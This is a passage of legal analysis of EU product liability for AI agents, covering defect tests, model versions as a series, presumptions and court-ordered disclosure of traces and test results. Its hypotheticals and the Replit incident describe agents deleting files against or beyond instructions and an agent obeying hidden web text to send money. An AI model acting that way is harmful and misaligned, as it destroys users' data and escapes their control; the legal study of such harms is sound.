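On one view, the harmful run itself shows the defect, just as a bottle that explodes is defective however many others left the factory intact. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) sets out the American categories behind this intuition. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the normal production process that affects one item or batch, while a design defect is a feature that brings more risk than benefit. The 2024 Directive has a single test for both.

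*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a paper on American law, argues that the strict liability that applies to manufacturing defects remains viable for AI. In design cases, American claimants usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which the paper regards as a drift back towards negligence. If courts judged the single run, claimants would not have to show this. Vendors would also have to pay for all 100 weekly accidents, and they could spread the cost over a million customers.

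But the bottle that explodes differs from the other bottles, usually because of a flaw in the glass, while the agent that deleted the photos was the same as every other copy. If one bad run proves that it was defective, then every agent that ever makes a harmful mistake is defective, and the requirement of a defect would exclude almost no claims. The structure of Article 10 also counts against this approach, because legislators would hardly have needed a presumption limited to obvious malfunctions if any harmful malfunction proved a defect.

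The alternative is to judge the agent by its overall record. Buiten (2023) argues in *Product Liability for Defective AI* that courts need to determine an acceptable failure rate for autonomous systems and decide how closely users must monitor them. Determining an acceptable rate requires a benchmark, and there are several possible ones.

The most intuitive benchmark for an agent is a careful human, but a court that compared only the number of mistakes would miss differences in severity. Suppose people tidying disks by hand delete the wrong files once in 20,000 tasks, and an agent does so once in 100,000. The agent looks five times as safe, but its mistakes may be more serious. A person who deleted the wrong holiday album would be unlikely to go on to erase its only backup, as an agent might.

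Comparing an agent with others avoids that problem, but if every vendor sells careless agents, the average agent will be careless too. And under Article 7(3), a claimant cannot prove a defect solely by showing that one competitor's agent errs only once in a million tasks.

Buiten herself favours a risk-utility test of the AI's design. *Operational Agency* (2026), another paper on American law, explains such a test through a formula from the judge Learned Hand. A firm falls short if

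B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. For an AI system, the precautions include content filters, human oversight and limits on launching further agents. The paper considers it an unreasonable design choice to rely on safeguards that are easy to get around when sturdier ones were feasible.

An agent can fail this test even if it makes a harmful error in only one task in 100,000. Suppose that one task in 50 involves deleting files, that all the harmful errors occur in those tasks, and that each error costs €1,500 to repair. The agent then errs in one deletion task in 2,000, for an expected loss of €0.75 per deletion task. If a request for approval takes five seconds and the user's time is worth €20 an hour, each request costs about €0.03, so asking is worthwhile if it prevents at least one error in 25. Keeping deleted files in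 a recycle bin for a month might cost even less. The agent would therefore be defective under this test.

The result depends heavily on which tasks are counted. Across all tasks, the expected loss is only €0.015, so asking for approval on every task would cost more than it could save. A vendor can make almost any agent look safe by counting each opened folder as a task. A more useful figure is how often the agent deletes the wrong files when it deletes files.

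| Comparison | Result for the agent that errs once in 100,000 tasks | What the claimant has to show |
|---|---|---|
| None: the single run decides | Defective | What the agent did in her run |
| A careful human | Probably not defective if people err more often | Human error rates and the severity of the errors |
| Other agents | Depends on the market; one better product is not enough | Competitors' error rates on similar tasks |
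| A safer design | Defective if a cheap safeguard would have prevented the loss | A workable safeguard, its cost and its effect |

The Directive does not prescribe any of these approaches, and Article 7 is broad enough for a court to combine them. A safer design seems the most promising basis for a claim, because the claimant can point to something specific the vendor left out. Overall error rates will matter more where no reasonable safeguard would have caught the mistake. But the objection in *Law Proofing the Future* applies to both, since each brings the court close to asking how careful the vendor was.

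### Copies of a model version as a series

If all copies of an agent are the same, proof that one is defective might be enough to show that the rest are. The Court of Justice considered a similar argument in *Boston Scientific* (joined cases C-503/13 and C-504/13). According to Reuters' *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery* (2015), the German importer of the company's pacemakers told doctors in 2005 that a sealing component might degrade and drain the battery early, and recommended that they consider replacing the devices. Health insurers then sought the cost of replacement operations, although nobody had shown that each patient's own pacemaker had the fault.

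The legal commentary *Don't skip a beat* quotes the central passage of the judgment, which says that where products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may classify all of them as defective without proof that the particular product is defective. The Court relied on the patients' vulnerability and the devices' "abnormal potential for damage". The commentary warns that manufacturers will pass on the cost of this liability and price out poorer patients.

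Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams (2015) read the ruling as limited to life-sustaining medical devices, but thought national courts might extend it to other products with a raised risk of early failure. Lonardo called the Court's notion of a defective product extensive, and noted that its reasoning largely followed the advisory opinion of Advocate General Bot. *Is There a Defect in the European Court's Defect Test?* (Bergkamp, 2017) treated the ruling as a problem of acceptable risk.

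Recital 30 of the 2024 Directive includes a version of the rule. Once someone has proved a defect in one product, a court may treat others from the same production series as defective too, without examining each one. This version seems narrower than the judgment's, which required only a potential defect in the series. The recital also introduces the rule with the example of life-sustaining devices, and the German government ties it to products with especially high safety expectations.

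On technical grounds, a version of an AI model fits the idea of a series better than pacemakers do. Every copy of a model version contains the same parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output, so all copies share any dangerous tendency, whereas many of the pacemakers may have had good seals. *Quando um dispositivo médico apresenta um defeito potencial* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, describes the affected products as those "of the same model". The phrase refers there to a product line, but it also suits identical copies of software well.

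People use models through agents, and agents built on the same model can differ in safety. Suppose two vendors build agents on a model that sometimes misjudges photo folders. When it does, one agent moves the files to a recycle bin, and the other erases them permanently. Perhaps only the second is unsafe, so proving that it is defective does not prove that the first is. The series should therefore include only agents with the same model version, standing instructions, controlling software and default permissions.

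Even then, a claimant would have to know which combination she was using. A vendor may change the standing instructions overnight or test two versions on different groups of customers. The notes an agent stores about its user could also make two copies behave differently.

The especially high safety expectations in recital 30 probably apply to an agent that adjusts an insulin pump, but probably not to a desktop agent that tidies files. The woman who lost her photos may not need the special rule, though. If another customer proves that the same version of the agent erases photo folders, a court can treat that as ordinary evidence about her copy. She would still have to show that this tendency, rather than her own settings or another program, caused her loss.

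### When a malfunction is obvious

A claimant can avoid the dispute over comparisons by relying on the presumption for obvious malfunctions in Article 10(2)(c). The claimant still has to show that the malfunction was obvious, that it happened in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances, and that it caused the damage.

Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes during foreseeable use. An injured customer should not have to commission a study of bottle design, because the existence of a defect in such circumstances is "undisputed". A workable reading of that word is that the malfunction must be plain to an ordinary observer without an expert's explanation. The word cannot mean that the vendor has to agree, because vendors would then contest every case.

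Foreseeable use covers the use the manufacturer intended, the ordinary use that follows from the product's design, and use that results from lawful and readily predictable human behaviour. Asking a desktop agent to free up disk space clearly qualifies. The German government's notes describe the last category as unlawful predictable behaviour, which reverses the English text and looks like a slip. If that wording were followed, a German vendor might face arguments that asking an agent to remove copy protection is foreseeable use.

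Causation is harder to prove for an agent than for an exploding bottle. The explosion and the cut it causes are visible at the same moment. When an agent deletes photos, their owner sees only that they are missing, and she has to rule out a failing disk, a synchronisation service or another program as the cause. Her chat history and the computer's own record of deleted files may be enough to do so.

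The German notes interpret "damage" in this rule as the initial injury, in her case the loss of the photos. She does not have to show under the same rules that the malfunction caused the €1,500 bill. The ordinary German rule on assessing losses applies to the bill, because the manufacturer knows no more about what caused it than she does.

### Which deletions count

A malfunction is easy to see when an agent deletes files without being told to. If a user asks an agent to rename one document and it wipes the folder, no ordinary observer would call that normal operation. The Greek photographer who asked for a cache to be cleared and lost an entire drive would have a similar argument. The malfunction is even clearer when an agent deletes data against an express instruction, as in the Replit incident, although the law would not cover the loss of a company's database.

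The hypothetical case is less clear, because freeing up disk space normally involves deleting something. The vendor can argue that photos take up space and that the agent did what it was asked. Syed and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent misreads an instruction and deletes files still in use because they match the word "old". If a user asks an agent to delete old files and it deletes her 2019 tax records, a court may well see a misunderstanding rather than an obvious malfunction.

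Her case is strong on one point, because the agent also erased the backup. People keep backups so that they can recover deleted files, and someone who asks for more space probably doesn't want to lose both copies. A court could reasonably find an obvious malfunction on that basis. Her case would be somewhat weaker if she had ticked a box allowing deletions without approval, but she would still have agreed only to the deletion of clutter.

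In Variant C, the agent follows hidden text and sends money to a stranger, which causes no damage that the Directive covers. If the hidden text had instead made the agent erase her photos, she would see a deletion she never asked for. The vendor would answer that nothing malfunctioned, because the model is built to read text and act on it, and a stranger abused this ability.

The vendor's answer should not defeat the presumption. The agent's user should not have to explain why it did something drastic that she never requested, just as a customer injured by an exploding bottle does not have to explain why it exploded. If the agent is defective, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the vendor's liability to her. A court could disagree and treat the event as a successful attack on software that worked normally.

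She would then have to prove under Article 7 that the agent's vulnerability made it defective. The vendor would probably argue that the public cannot expect complete resistance to prompt injection if no developer can provide it. She could reply that the public can at least expect a vendor not to let an agent read strangers' web pages and permanently erase files without a check in between. This argument for a safer design does not depend on whether anyone can build a model that resists every attack.

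### Bad choices in normal operation

The presumption is of little help when an agent does what it was built to do but chooses badly. Suppose a homeowner asks her agent to keep heating costs down while she is away. It sets the temperature to 8°C, which is adequate for many houses, but a pipe in her uninsulated outer wall freezes and bursts. The agent understood the request, sent its command correctly and stayed within its permissions. It would have done better to ask about the pipes or check the forecast, but failing to do so is not an obvious malfunction.

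An agent told to remove duplicate photos might keep the small copies and delete the large originals. Some people would call this a malfunction, and others a poor way of deciding which copy to keep. If reasonable observers can disagree about this, the malfunction is probably not obvious.

The claimant then has to return to Article 7 and show what safety the public could expect of the agent's judgement. She might argue that it should have asked before deleting originals, or that it chooses the wrong copy too often. She needs to know what safeguards the vendor considered to make the first argument, and she needs the vendor's test results to make the second. As models improve, crude malfunctions will probably become rarer, and a larger share of the remaining accidents will involve the agent's judgement.

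## How a court orders the disclosure of evidence

Article 9 of the 2024 Directive lets a claimant ask the court to order disclosure of test results and design records that only the vendor has. It sets several conditions for disclosure and leaves much of the detail to national law.

### The steps to an order

The injured person has to sue before she can ask the court to order disclosure. The European Parliament and Council gave this right to people who are already claiming compensation before a national court. In its notes on the German bill, the federal government concludes that the lawsuit must be pending when she makes the request.

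She then has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. According to the German notes, it is usually enough if she coherently sets out every condition of the claim and concrete signs make it somewhat likely that the claim exists. The notes take this test from a 2023 ruling of Germany's Federal Court of Justice on a similar rule in competition law.

The claimant must prove, among other things, that the agent was defective, and she needs the evidence to do that. A court cannot expect her to know already what went wrong inside the agent, or disclosure would help only people who no longer need it. It can still expect her to collect the evidence within her reach. A statement that her photos disappeared a week after she installed the agent is probably not enough. Her chat history, a system log that shows the deletion a minute after her request, and the fact that the agent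 also erased the backup should be enough.

The court must then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The trace of her run is relevant, unlike the vendor's advertising budget. Evidence at the vendor's disposal seems to include more than the files on its own servers. If the vendor's contract lets it download logs from the model developer, those logs are arguably at its disposal even if it has never downloaded them.

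The order may cover only what is necessary and proportionate. If the claimant's computer already holds the full trace, she does not need the vendor's copy. Proportionality depends on the cost of disclosure and the sensitivity of the information. Exporting one trace might take an engineer a few minutes, whereas assembling the model's training data could cost many times the €1,500 she is claiming and would do little to explain why the agent deleted one folder. Under Recital 42, courts should also prevent non-specific searches for information that is irrelevant to the case.

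Article 9 does not mention the size of the claim, but judges will find it hard to ignore. Spending €20,000 to review a test archive may be reasonable after a serious injury but excessive after the loss of a photo album. Small claims are therefore at a disadvantage, and many claims over agents will be small. Combining them would help, and Article 5 allows claims by someone who acts for several injured people under EU or national law. A consumer association that sued for 500 users with the same €1,500 loss would be claiming €750,000, and could justify a much more expensive search.

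Under Article 9(6), the court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. The trace of a long run may fill thousands of lines in a format meant for machines, so a timeline of the agent's actions and their results would be a sensible choice. Because the defendant would decide what to include in the timeline, the claimant should ask for the raw file too.

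### Documents that the vendor has to compile

Recital 42 extends disclosure to documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying the available evidence. For example, a vendor may have a million traces and a folder of complaints, but no document showing how often its agent deletes the wrong files. A court could still order the vendor to compile one from those records.

The Court of Justice had already decided the same question for competition law in *PACCAR* (C-163/21) in November 2022. The European Commission had found that truck makers colluded over list prices. Truck buyers then asked a court in Barcelona to order the manufacturer DAF and its parent company PACCAR to disclose evidence that included lists of models and their prices. The companies objected that they would have to create some of these documents.

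The Court held that a defendant may have to create new documents from information, knowledge or data in its control. It reasoned that some claimants would struggle to enforce competition law if they could never ask for this. But national courts must check that a request is not so broad that it imposes disproportionate cost or work.

The German notes cite *PACCAR* as a guide to Article 9. The ruling could matter a great deal for agents, because claimants could use it to obtain the error rate for deletion tasks alone. If the vendor's traces are in a searchable database, the vendor can count the deletion tasks and check how many users tried to restore something within a day, which would give a rough but useful measure. If the records are free text, somebody would have to read a sample, and whether the request was proportionate would depend on the size of that sample.

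Compiling existing evidence is different from generating new data, which neither the recital nor *PACCAR* seems to cover. For example, the claimant might want the vendor to run the agent 1,000 times on a copy of her disk, or the developer's researchers to study the model's internal workings and find out why it deleted the folder. She could instead ask the court to appoint an expert to run the agent, and use disclosure to find out which model version and settings the expert should test. This works only while that version still exists, and developers regularly retire old versions.

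### What to ask for after an agent's error

The table lists the main evidence about an agent's error, with the objections that a vendor or developer is likely to raise.

| Evidence | What it could prove | Who holds it | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace of the run | Which action caused the loss, what the agent had read before, and whether it asked for approval | Vendor or user's computer; developer for text that passed through its servers | Nobody stored it, or it contains confidential text |
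| Instructions | Whether the vendor told the agent to delete freely, and whether the user's request covered the files | Vendor for the standing text; user, vendor or both for the request | The standing text is a trade secret |
| Model and software versions | Which tests, complaints and fixes concern the user's copy | Vendor and developer | The developer changed the model without telling the vendor |
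| Permission settings | Whether deletion without approval was the default or the user's choice | Vendor for the defaults; user's device or account for changes | She chose the setting herself |
| Pre-release test results | Whether the vendor knew of the danger, and which safeguards it considered | Vendor for the agent; developer for the model | Trade secrets; the request is too broad; the tests used another version |
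| Reports of similar incidents | That the same version harmed other users in the same way | Vendor; in part the developer, app stores and authorities | Other customers' privacy; the cases differ |
| Changes since the loss | That a safer design was possible, and perhaps what it cost | Vendor and developer | A later improvement does not prove a defect |

The trace is usually the best place to start, because it is easy to export and may show which of the other items matter. For example, the claimant hardly needs the model's safety tests if the trace shows that the controlling software skipped a request for approval, but she does need them if the software worked as designed and the model chose the wrong folder.

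Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and a trace may include this text or a summary of it. A line that classes the photo folder as clutter would help her explain the accident to a judge. But such a line is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers have found that reasoning text can omit things that influenced the model's output. Developers may also resist disclosing the full text because competitors could use it to train their own models.

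Test results will probably cause the most argument. A vendor may have run thousands of tests, on everything from spelling to payments, and a request for all of them is likely to be refused. The claimant should ask for tests on the deletion of personal files and backups, and for any record of how the vendor decided whether the agent should ask the user before deleting them. That record could be more useful than the tests, because it may describe a safer design and how long it would have taken to add. For example, it may show that an engineer proposed a recycle bin and the vendor rejected it because it would have delayed the launch by a week.

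A claimant can use complaints from other customers to answer the objection that her case was a freak event. Privacy is seldom a reason to refuse disclosure, because the vendor can first remove names and file contents. The vendor has a better argument against disclosure if the other users ran a different version or had changed the settings, so the claimant also needs the version history.

The objection to disclosing later changes is weak, since they can still serve as evidence that a safer design was possible.

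### A request in the hypothetical case

In the hypothetical case, the consumer would sue the Dutch vendor in Germany for €1,500 and attach the recovery firm's invoice, her chat history and the system log. Her request could read:

> The claimant asks the court to order the defendant to disclose:
>
> 1. the trace of the run that deleted her photos and their backup, as a raw file and as a timeline in plain language; if any part is missing, a statement of what the defendant recorded, where it stored the record and when it erased it;
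> 2. the standing instructions and default permissions that applied to her copy of the agent on that day, and any changes to the permissions made from her account;
> 3. the versions of the model and the controlling software that her copy used on that day;
> 4. the results of pre-release tests on those versions, so far as they concern the deletion of personal files or backups, and any record of a decision on whether the agent should ask before deleting;
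> 5. a list, compiled from complaints and error reports, of cases in which those versions deleted files that the user had not asked to delete, with dates and file types but without names;
> 6. all changes since that day to how the agent deletes files, asks for approval or treats backups, with the reasons recorded at the time.
>
> The claimant does not object to the court classifying items 2 and 4 as confidential.

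The statement in item 1 goes beyond existing documents, but *PACCAR* supports it because the ruling covers a defendant's knowledge as well as its data. The statement also prevents the vendor from answering only that it has no trace. A vendor that refuses to comply with the order risks a presumption that its agent was defective.

Under Recital 43, national law determines how precise a request must be. German competition law requires claimants to describe the evidence as precisely as they can from facts available to them with reasonable effort. A German court could sensibly use the same standard here. The claimant cannot know what the vendor calls its test reports, so a description by subject should be enough. A judge is most likely to narrow item 4, for instance to tests from the last few months before release.

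In variant B, she would also ask for the temperature readings the agent received and every command it sent to the heating, with the time of each command. In variant C, she cannot get disclosure under Article 9, because the Directive does not cover the stolen money.

She would have the same problem with a claim based on fault. In his opinion on the German government's bill, Wagner lists the German statutes that already grant access to an opponent's evidence, including those on patents, copyright, competition and investor claims. He finds it absurd that someone whose patent has been infringed has this right while someone injured in a road accident does not. The bill's disclosure right apparently does not cover fault-based claims, even against a manufacturer, so a company whose database an agent deletes cannot rely on the new rules. Wagner proposes a general right to disclosure in all civil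 cases.

### Getting evidence before a lawsuit

Article 9(7) preserves existing national rules on pre-trial disclosure but does not create any. The withdrawn proposal would have let some potential claimants obtain evidence before suing. The German bill does not add such a right, and Wagner sees little practical need for one. He expects the disclosure rules to influence negotiations before a lawsuit, because a vendor with a good defence has a reason to show its evidence early and deter a hopeless claim. If the vendor refuses, he advises the injured person to sue at once and obtain disclosure through the lawsuit.

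This advice suits people who can afford to sue on a suspicion. In Germany, the losing party generally pays the winner's legal costs. A claimant who sues over €1,500 and then learns from the trace that another program deleted her photos may owe more than she was claiming. She would be much better off seeing the trace before suing.

National law offers some ways to do so. The three countries involved in the hypothetical case differ considerably:

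- In Germany, she can apply for independent evidence proceedings before she sues. A court-appointed expert can then examine her disk and report on the cause of the damage and the cost of repair. This preserves evidence that she already has, but gives her no general right to the vendor's records.
- In the Netherlands, where the vendor has its seat, the law of evidence changed in January 2025. A person with a sufficient interest can now demand specified data about a legal relationship to which she is a party from whoever holds them, and a court can enforce this before any lawsuit on the claim itself. The trace of her run should qualify, while a general request for test reports may be too vague.
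- In the United States, where the model developer is based, a federal court can order a person or firm in its district to provide evidence for a foreign case. The Supreme Court held in *Intel v. AMD* (2004) that the foreign case need not have started, as long as it is within reasonable contemplation. This is the only one of the three that clearly reaches the developer, but the judge has discretion to refuse, and an American lawyer would cost far more than €1,500.

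The Dutch route looks the most useful for her, although she would need a lawyer in a second country. An insurer that has paid many similar claims, or an association representing many users, might find the American route worthwhile.

Data protection law offers a cheaper way to get some evidence. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask any firm that decides how to use their personal data for a copy of those data. The firm normally has a month to answer, and the first copy is free. In *FT v DW* (C-307/22), decided in 2023, a German patient suspected that his dentist had made mistakes and wanted his records for a possible claim. The Court of Justice held that the dentist had to provide them free of charge, even though the patient's purpose was unrelated to data protection.

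A trace linked to her account contains her request, the names of her files and what the agent did with them. Most of this should count as personal data, so she can ask for it before spending anything on a lawsuit. The vendor's standing instructions and test results are not data about her, so she would still need Article 9 for those. In November 2025, the Commission proposed letting firms refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than data protection, which could allow a vendor to refuse a request like hers.

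She may also want an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Providing a complex formula would not satisfy this duty, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might.

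This right to an explanation concerns automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. An agent that rejects someone's rental application probably makes such a decision, but it is doubtful whether one that deletes a folder does. The judgment could still help a court apply Article 9(6). A file of model parameters is no easier to understand than a credit formula, so a vendor could instead explain that, with a different default setting, the software would have paused before deleting the folder.

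### Evidence held by firms outside the case

If the consumer sues only the vendor, the Directive does not require the American model developer to disclose anything, even if its tests showed that the model mistakes photo folders for clutter.

She could also sue the developer, as the manufacturer of a component. Article 9 would then apply to the developer's records, because it would be a defendant. But she would have to make it plausible that the model was defective, and she would risk paying a second opponent's costs. It may therefore be wiser to sue the vendor first and add the developer if the trace suggests that the model was at fault. The vendor would have its own reason to cooperate at that stage, since evidence against the model could help it recover some of the compensation from the developer.

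German courts also have an older, discretionary power to order third parties to produce documents. A party must refer to the document she wants, which is difficult if she does not know that a test report exists. German courts also cannot easily enforce such an order against a company in California.

Public authorities also hold evidence, because manufacturers have to report certain safety problems to them. Wagner thinks a right of access to those reports would have been an obvious addition to the German bill. He doubts whether Germany was free to add it, because the Directive generally forbids stricter national rules and the exception in Article 9(7) mentions only pre-trial disclosure. Recital 43 suggests Germany was free to do so, since it lists disclosure by third parties among the matters the Directive does not regulate.

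### Evidence from the claimant

Under Article 9(2), a defendant can also obtain evidence from the claimant if it has demonstrated that it needs the evidence to defend itself. According to Wagner, the Commission's proposal provided only for disclosure by defendants, and legislators added disclosure by claimants during the negotiations.

When an agent runs on the user's own computer, the vendor's right to disclosure may matter as much as the claimant's. The vendor will want to see everything she typed, the permissions she set, any connectors she installed and the other programs that could have deleted the photos. It may also look for reasons the law does not cover her loss, such as that she used the photos for freelance work or can get copies online for free.

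A personal computer contains bank statements, messages and medical letters, and the agent's trace may quote from any of them. The test of necessity and proportionality protects the computer's owner as well as the vendor. A court could limit disclosure to the system log for the day of the loss and the list of files in the affected folders. If the vendor needs more, a neutral expert could copy the disk and extract only the relevant parts.

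The claimant should therefore preserve her own evidence early. Continued use of the computer may overwrite deleted files and logs, and a recovery firm's work can also change the disk. She should have the disk copied in full before the firm starts, and ask the vendor in writing to keep its records of the run.

If the claimant refuses to disclose evidence, national law determines the consequences, because Article 10's presumption for non-disclosure applies only against defendants. A judge who may weigh the evidence freely could conclude that the chat history she withheld would have harmed her case.

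### The fear of fishing

German industry opposed these rules. DIHK, the national chamber of industry and commerce, objects in *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that they contradict basic principles of German civil procedure. It warns that companies will have to produce elaborate documentation to protect themselves from "fishing" requests, in which claimants hope to discover a claim in their opponent's files. In the Lobbyregister des Bundestages (2026), the industry federation BDI warns of abusive lawsuits and calls for courts to read the new provisions narrowly.

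Wagner replies that these warnings come too late, because the EU decided in favour of disclosure when it adopted Article 9 and the German parliament has to implement that decision. He is right about the principle, but the federation is asking judges to read the article narrowly, and judges still have some discretion. National law determines how precise a request must be, and two judges may reasonably disagree about what is proportionate.

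The fear also seems exaggerated for consumer claims over agents. A claimant needs a plausible case before she can ask for evidence, and according to Recital 42, courts should refuse vague searches. The German government expects the disclosure rules to cost businesses only about €26,000 a year in total, and the courts about €35,000, so it seems to expect very few orders. These figures may be too low, because a single dispute over a large archive of traces could cost more.

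### Trade secrets

A vendor cannot refuse disclosure by calling its standing instructions a trade secret. Article 9 requires the court to consider the need for secrecy when it decides what to order, and allows it to keep what the defendant discloses confidential. Recital 45 mentions redacted documents and limits on who may read the files or attend the hearing.

Section 19 of the German bill applies the procedure from the country's trade secrets act. The court may classify information as confidential if it could be a trade secret, on a party's request or on its own initiative, and the vendor does not have to prove that it is one. According to the Bundesregierung, the classification has these effects:

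- anyone who receives the information must keep it confidential and may not use it outside the case, even after the case ends;
- the court can punish breaches;
- outsiders who may inspect the court file see only a redacted version;
- the court can restrict documents and hearings to a few reliable people, but at least one person from each party and that party's lawyers must have access.

The Bundestag's legal affairs committee issued a report and a recommendation before the vote on 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), so parties should check these details against the act as published in the federal gazette.

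The guarantee of access for both parties is the main point of dispute. Wagner calls urgently for an *in camera* procedure, in which only the court and neutral people such as experts see the secret, and the claimant and in some cases her lawyers are excluded. He concedes that this restricts her right to be heard, but argues that it helps her enforce her claim while respecting the defendant's legitimate interest in secrecy. EU law on trade secrets guarantees access for one person from each party, but in his view this applies only to disputes about the secrets themselves, so Germany could set a different rule for product liability.

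His proposal might well lead to more disclosure. A developer that wants to keep its test methods secret will fight an order less hard if no opponent can read them, and a judge will find the order easier to justify. But nobody on the claimant's side could then challenge the expert. For example, the expert might report that the agent passed its deletion tests. The claimant's lawyer might have noticed that every test used an empty disk with no backup, but she can't point this out if she has never seen the tests.

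*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* offers a partial model. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if access would endanger a trade secret. The Court of Justice rejected such a blanket rule and required the firm to submit the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or the court, which must weigh the interests in each case and decide how much the other side may see. Wagner's procedure would go further by letting the court decide the whole case on evidence that the claimant never sees.

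A court could set different access rules for different kinds of evidence. There is little reason to keep the trace of the claimant's own run from her, because it records what happened to her files on her computer. The vendor might redact its standing instructions to the agent, which her lawyer and an expert could still read under a duty of confidentiality. The case for excluding both her and her lawyer is strongest for the developer's unpublished safety tests, especially if they describe methods that still work for making the model misbehave.

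## What follows when evidence is withheld or was never kept

A vendor that does not comply with a disclosure order may lose the dispute over whether its agent was defective. Article 10(2)(a) of the 2024 Directive requires the court to presume a defect if the defendant "fails to disclose relevant evidence pursuant to Article 9(1)". The claimant does not have to show that the missing evidence would have helped her. Schmidt-Kessel describes the presumption as a sanction, and recital 46 justifies it as an incentive to comply.

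Under the German government's bill, the presumption applies only if the defendant has disobeyed a court order to disclose evidence. A vendor that merely ignores its customer's emails does not trigger it.

### What the claimant still has to prove

The presumption covers only the defect. The woman who lost her photos would still have to prove that she lost €1,500 and that the defect caused the loss. At the German parliament's expert hearing in April 2026, Schmidt-Kessel called it striking that withholding evidence has no direct effect on causation. He saw some room for Germany to add a presumption of causation, but considered it risky (hearing transcript, Deutscher Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 31*, 2026).

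The risk comes from the Directive's ban on stricter national rules. Wagner (2026) notes in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* that the Court of Justice struck down a French rule that extended the 1985 Directive to property used for work.

The claimant may not need a new rule to establish causation. Under Article 10(3), the court presumes causation once it is established that the product is defective and that the damage is typical of that defect. If the vendor has withheld everything, though, nobody knows which defect the court is presuming. A sensible solution would be to presume the defect she alleged when she made her claim plausible, which here is that the agent erases personal files without asking. Lost photos are typical of that defect, so Article 10(3) would apply.

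The vendor could object that a presumed defect is not an "established" one. The objection seems weak because a presumption requires the court to treat the fact as established, but no court has ruled on it. The vendor could also try to show that a failing disk destroyed the photos, so the claimant should still produce her system log.

### Refusal and partial disclosure

The presumption of defect clearly applies if the vendor has the trace and refuses a court order to disclose it. Trade secrets don't excuse the refusal, because the court already weighed them when deciding what to order.

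Some vendors may still prefer to disobey a disclosure order. In the hypothetical case, disobeying would probably cost the vendor €1,500 plus legal costs, and the customer would not see its test reports. The presumption applies only in that lawsuit, so the next customer would need her own order. Disobeying would be much less attractive in a €500,000 injury case.

A vendor might disclose only part of the evidence, such as the trace without the tool results, or a test summary without the failed tests. Article 10(2)(a) covers a failure to disclose "relevant evidence" and doesn't require that all of it be withheld, so one missing item can be enough. It would be harsh to presume a defect because an engineer overlooked one log file out of 40. A court could avoid this by pointing out the gap and setting a deadline to fill it before applying the presumption.

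It is harder to determine whether a vendor has failed to disclose evidence when the material it delivers is unreadable. The presumption of defect in Article 10(2)(a) refers only to Article 9(1), while Article 9(6) gives the court the power to demand an understandable form. A vendor could therefore argue that it complied by delivering 200,000 lines of raw data. But Article 9(1) makes disclosure subject to the conditions in the rest of the article, and the German bill requires the court to order disclosure in accordance with the bill's paragraph on form. On that reading, raw data would not satisfy an order for a readable timeline. If the order does not mention the form, the vendor has the better argument, unless it has encrypted the file and kept the key.

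### Traces that the vendor deleted or never made

Article 9(1) covers evidence "that is at the defendant's disposal". Suppose the vendor erases every trace after 30 days. The agent deletes the photos on 10 January, the vendor erases the trace on 9 February, and the customer sues in June. The trace no longer exists when the court orders disclosure, so on the article's wording the presumption does not arise.

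The presumption of defect should arise if the vendor erases the trace after the order, because the trace was at its disposal when it became obliged to disclose it. The law is unsettled for the period in which the vendor knows about the lawsuit but has received no order. The Directive's purpose favours the claimant, who can argue that the presumption is a poor incentive if a defendant can escape it by letting its deletion schedule run. The vendor can reply that the wording favours its position, since the Directive contains no duty to preserve evidence, unlike the withdrawn AI Liability Directive proposal, which provided for preservation orders.

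A deleted trace may also survive in a backup or in an email to the support team, and these copies are still at the vendor's disposal. If a party denies having a document, German courts can question that party about where it is.

If the vendor never recorded the run, its position is stronger. Under *PACCAR*, a court can order new documents compiled from existing data, but here there are no data to compile. The vendor may still have fragments, such as billing records that show when and how often the agent called the model. The chamber of industry and commerce warned that firms may find it prudent to document more, but Article 9 does not require them to.

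### Records held by the model developer

The American developer may have the only copy of the text its model received and produced. If the customer sues only the Dutch vendor, the presumption depends on whether that copy is at the vendor's disposal. It arguably is if the contract lets the vendor download it, or if both firms belong to the same group and the vendor can get the file by asking.

If the developer keeps the copy only for its own checks and rejects the vendor's request, the vendor cannot disclose it. The presumption should then not arise, provided the vendor can show that it asked. A court might decide otherwise if the vendor had 30 days to download the file and waited until day 40.

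If the claimant sues the model's developer as well as the agent's vendor, and the developer disobeys a disclosure order, the court must presume a defect in "the product". That could mean the model alone or the whole agent. The first reading seems better, because it would be unfair to presume a defect against the vendor when another firm disobeyed.

### Products that lack a required log

A missing record can also lead to a presumption of defect under Article 10(2)(b), which applies when a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement. Under recital 46, this includes products that lack a logging capability when EU or national law requires them to have it. The claimant does not need a disclosure order, and the vendor's having nothing to disclose does not prevent the presumption.

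This works only where the law requires a log, as the EU AI Act does for high-risk AI systems. Many desktop agents will probably not be covered by such a requirement. The Bundesregierung's bill requires the breach of a binding safety rule, so a product's inability to record its use is not enough by itself. The notes on the bill might suggest otherwise, because they paraphrase the recital without mentioning that the law must require the log.

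The recital concerns the product's ability to log. If an agent kept a log and the vendor deleted it after a week, there is a breach only if the law also required the vendor to keep it longer.

### German rules on destroyed evidence

National procedural law may help where Article 10(2)(a) does not. In Germany, the relevant doctrine is obstruction of proof (*Beweisvereitelung*). Under section 444 of the Code of Civil Procedure, if a party destroys a document to keep it from its opponent, the court may treat the opponent's account of the contents as proved. Section 371 has a similar rule for objects that a court would inspect, including electronic files such as a trace.

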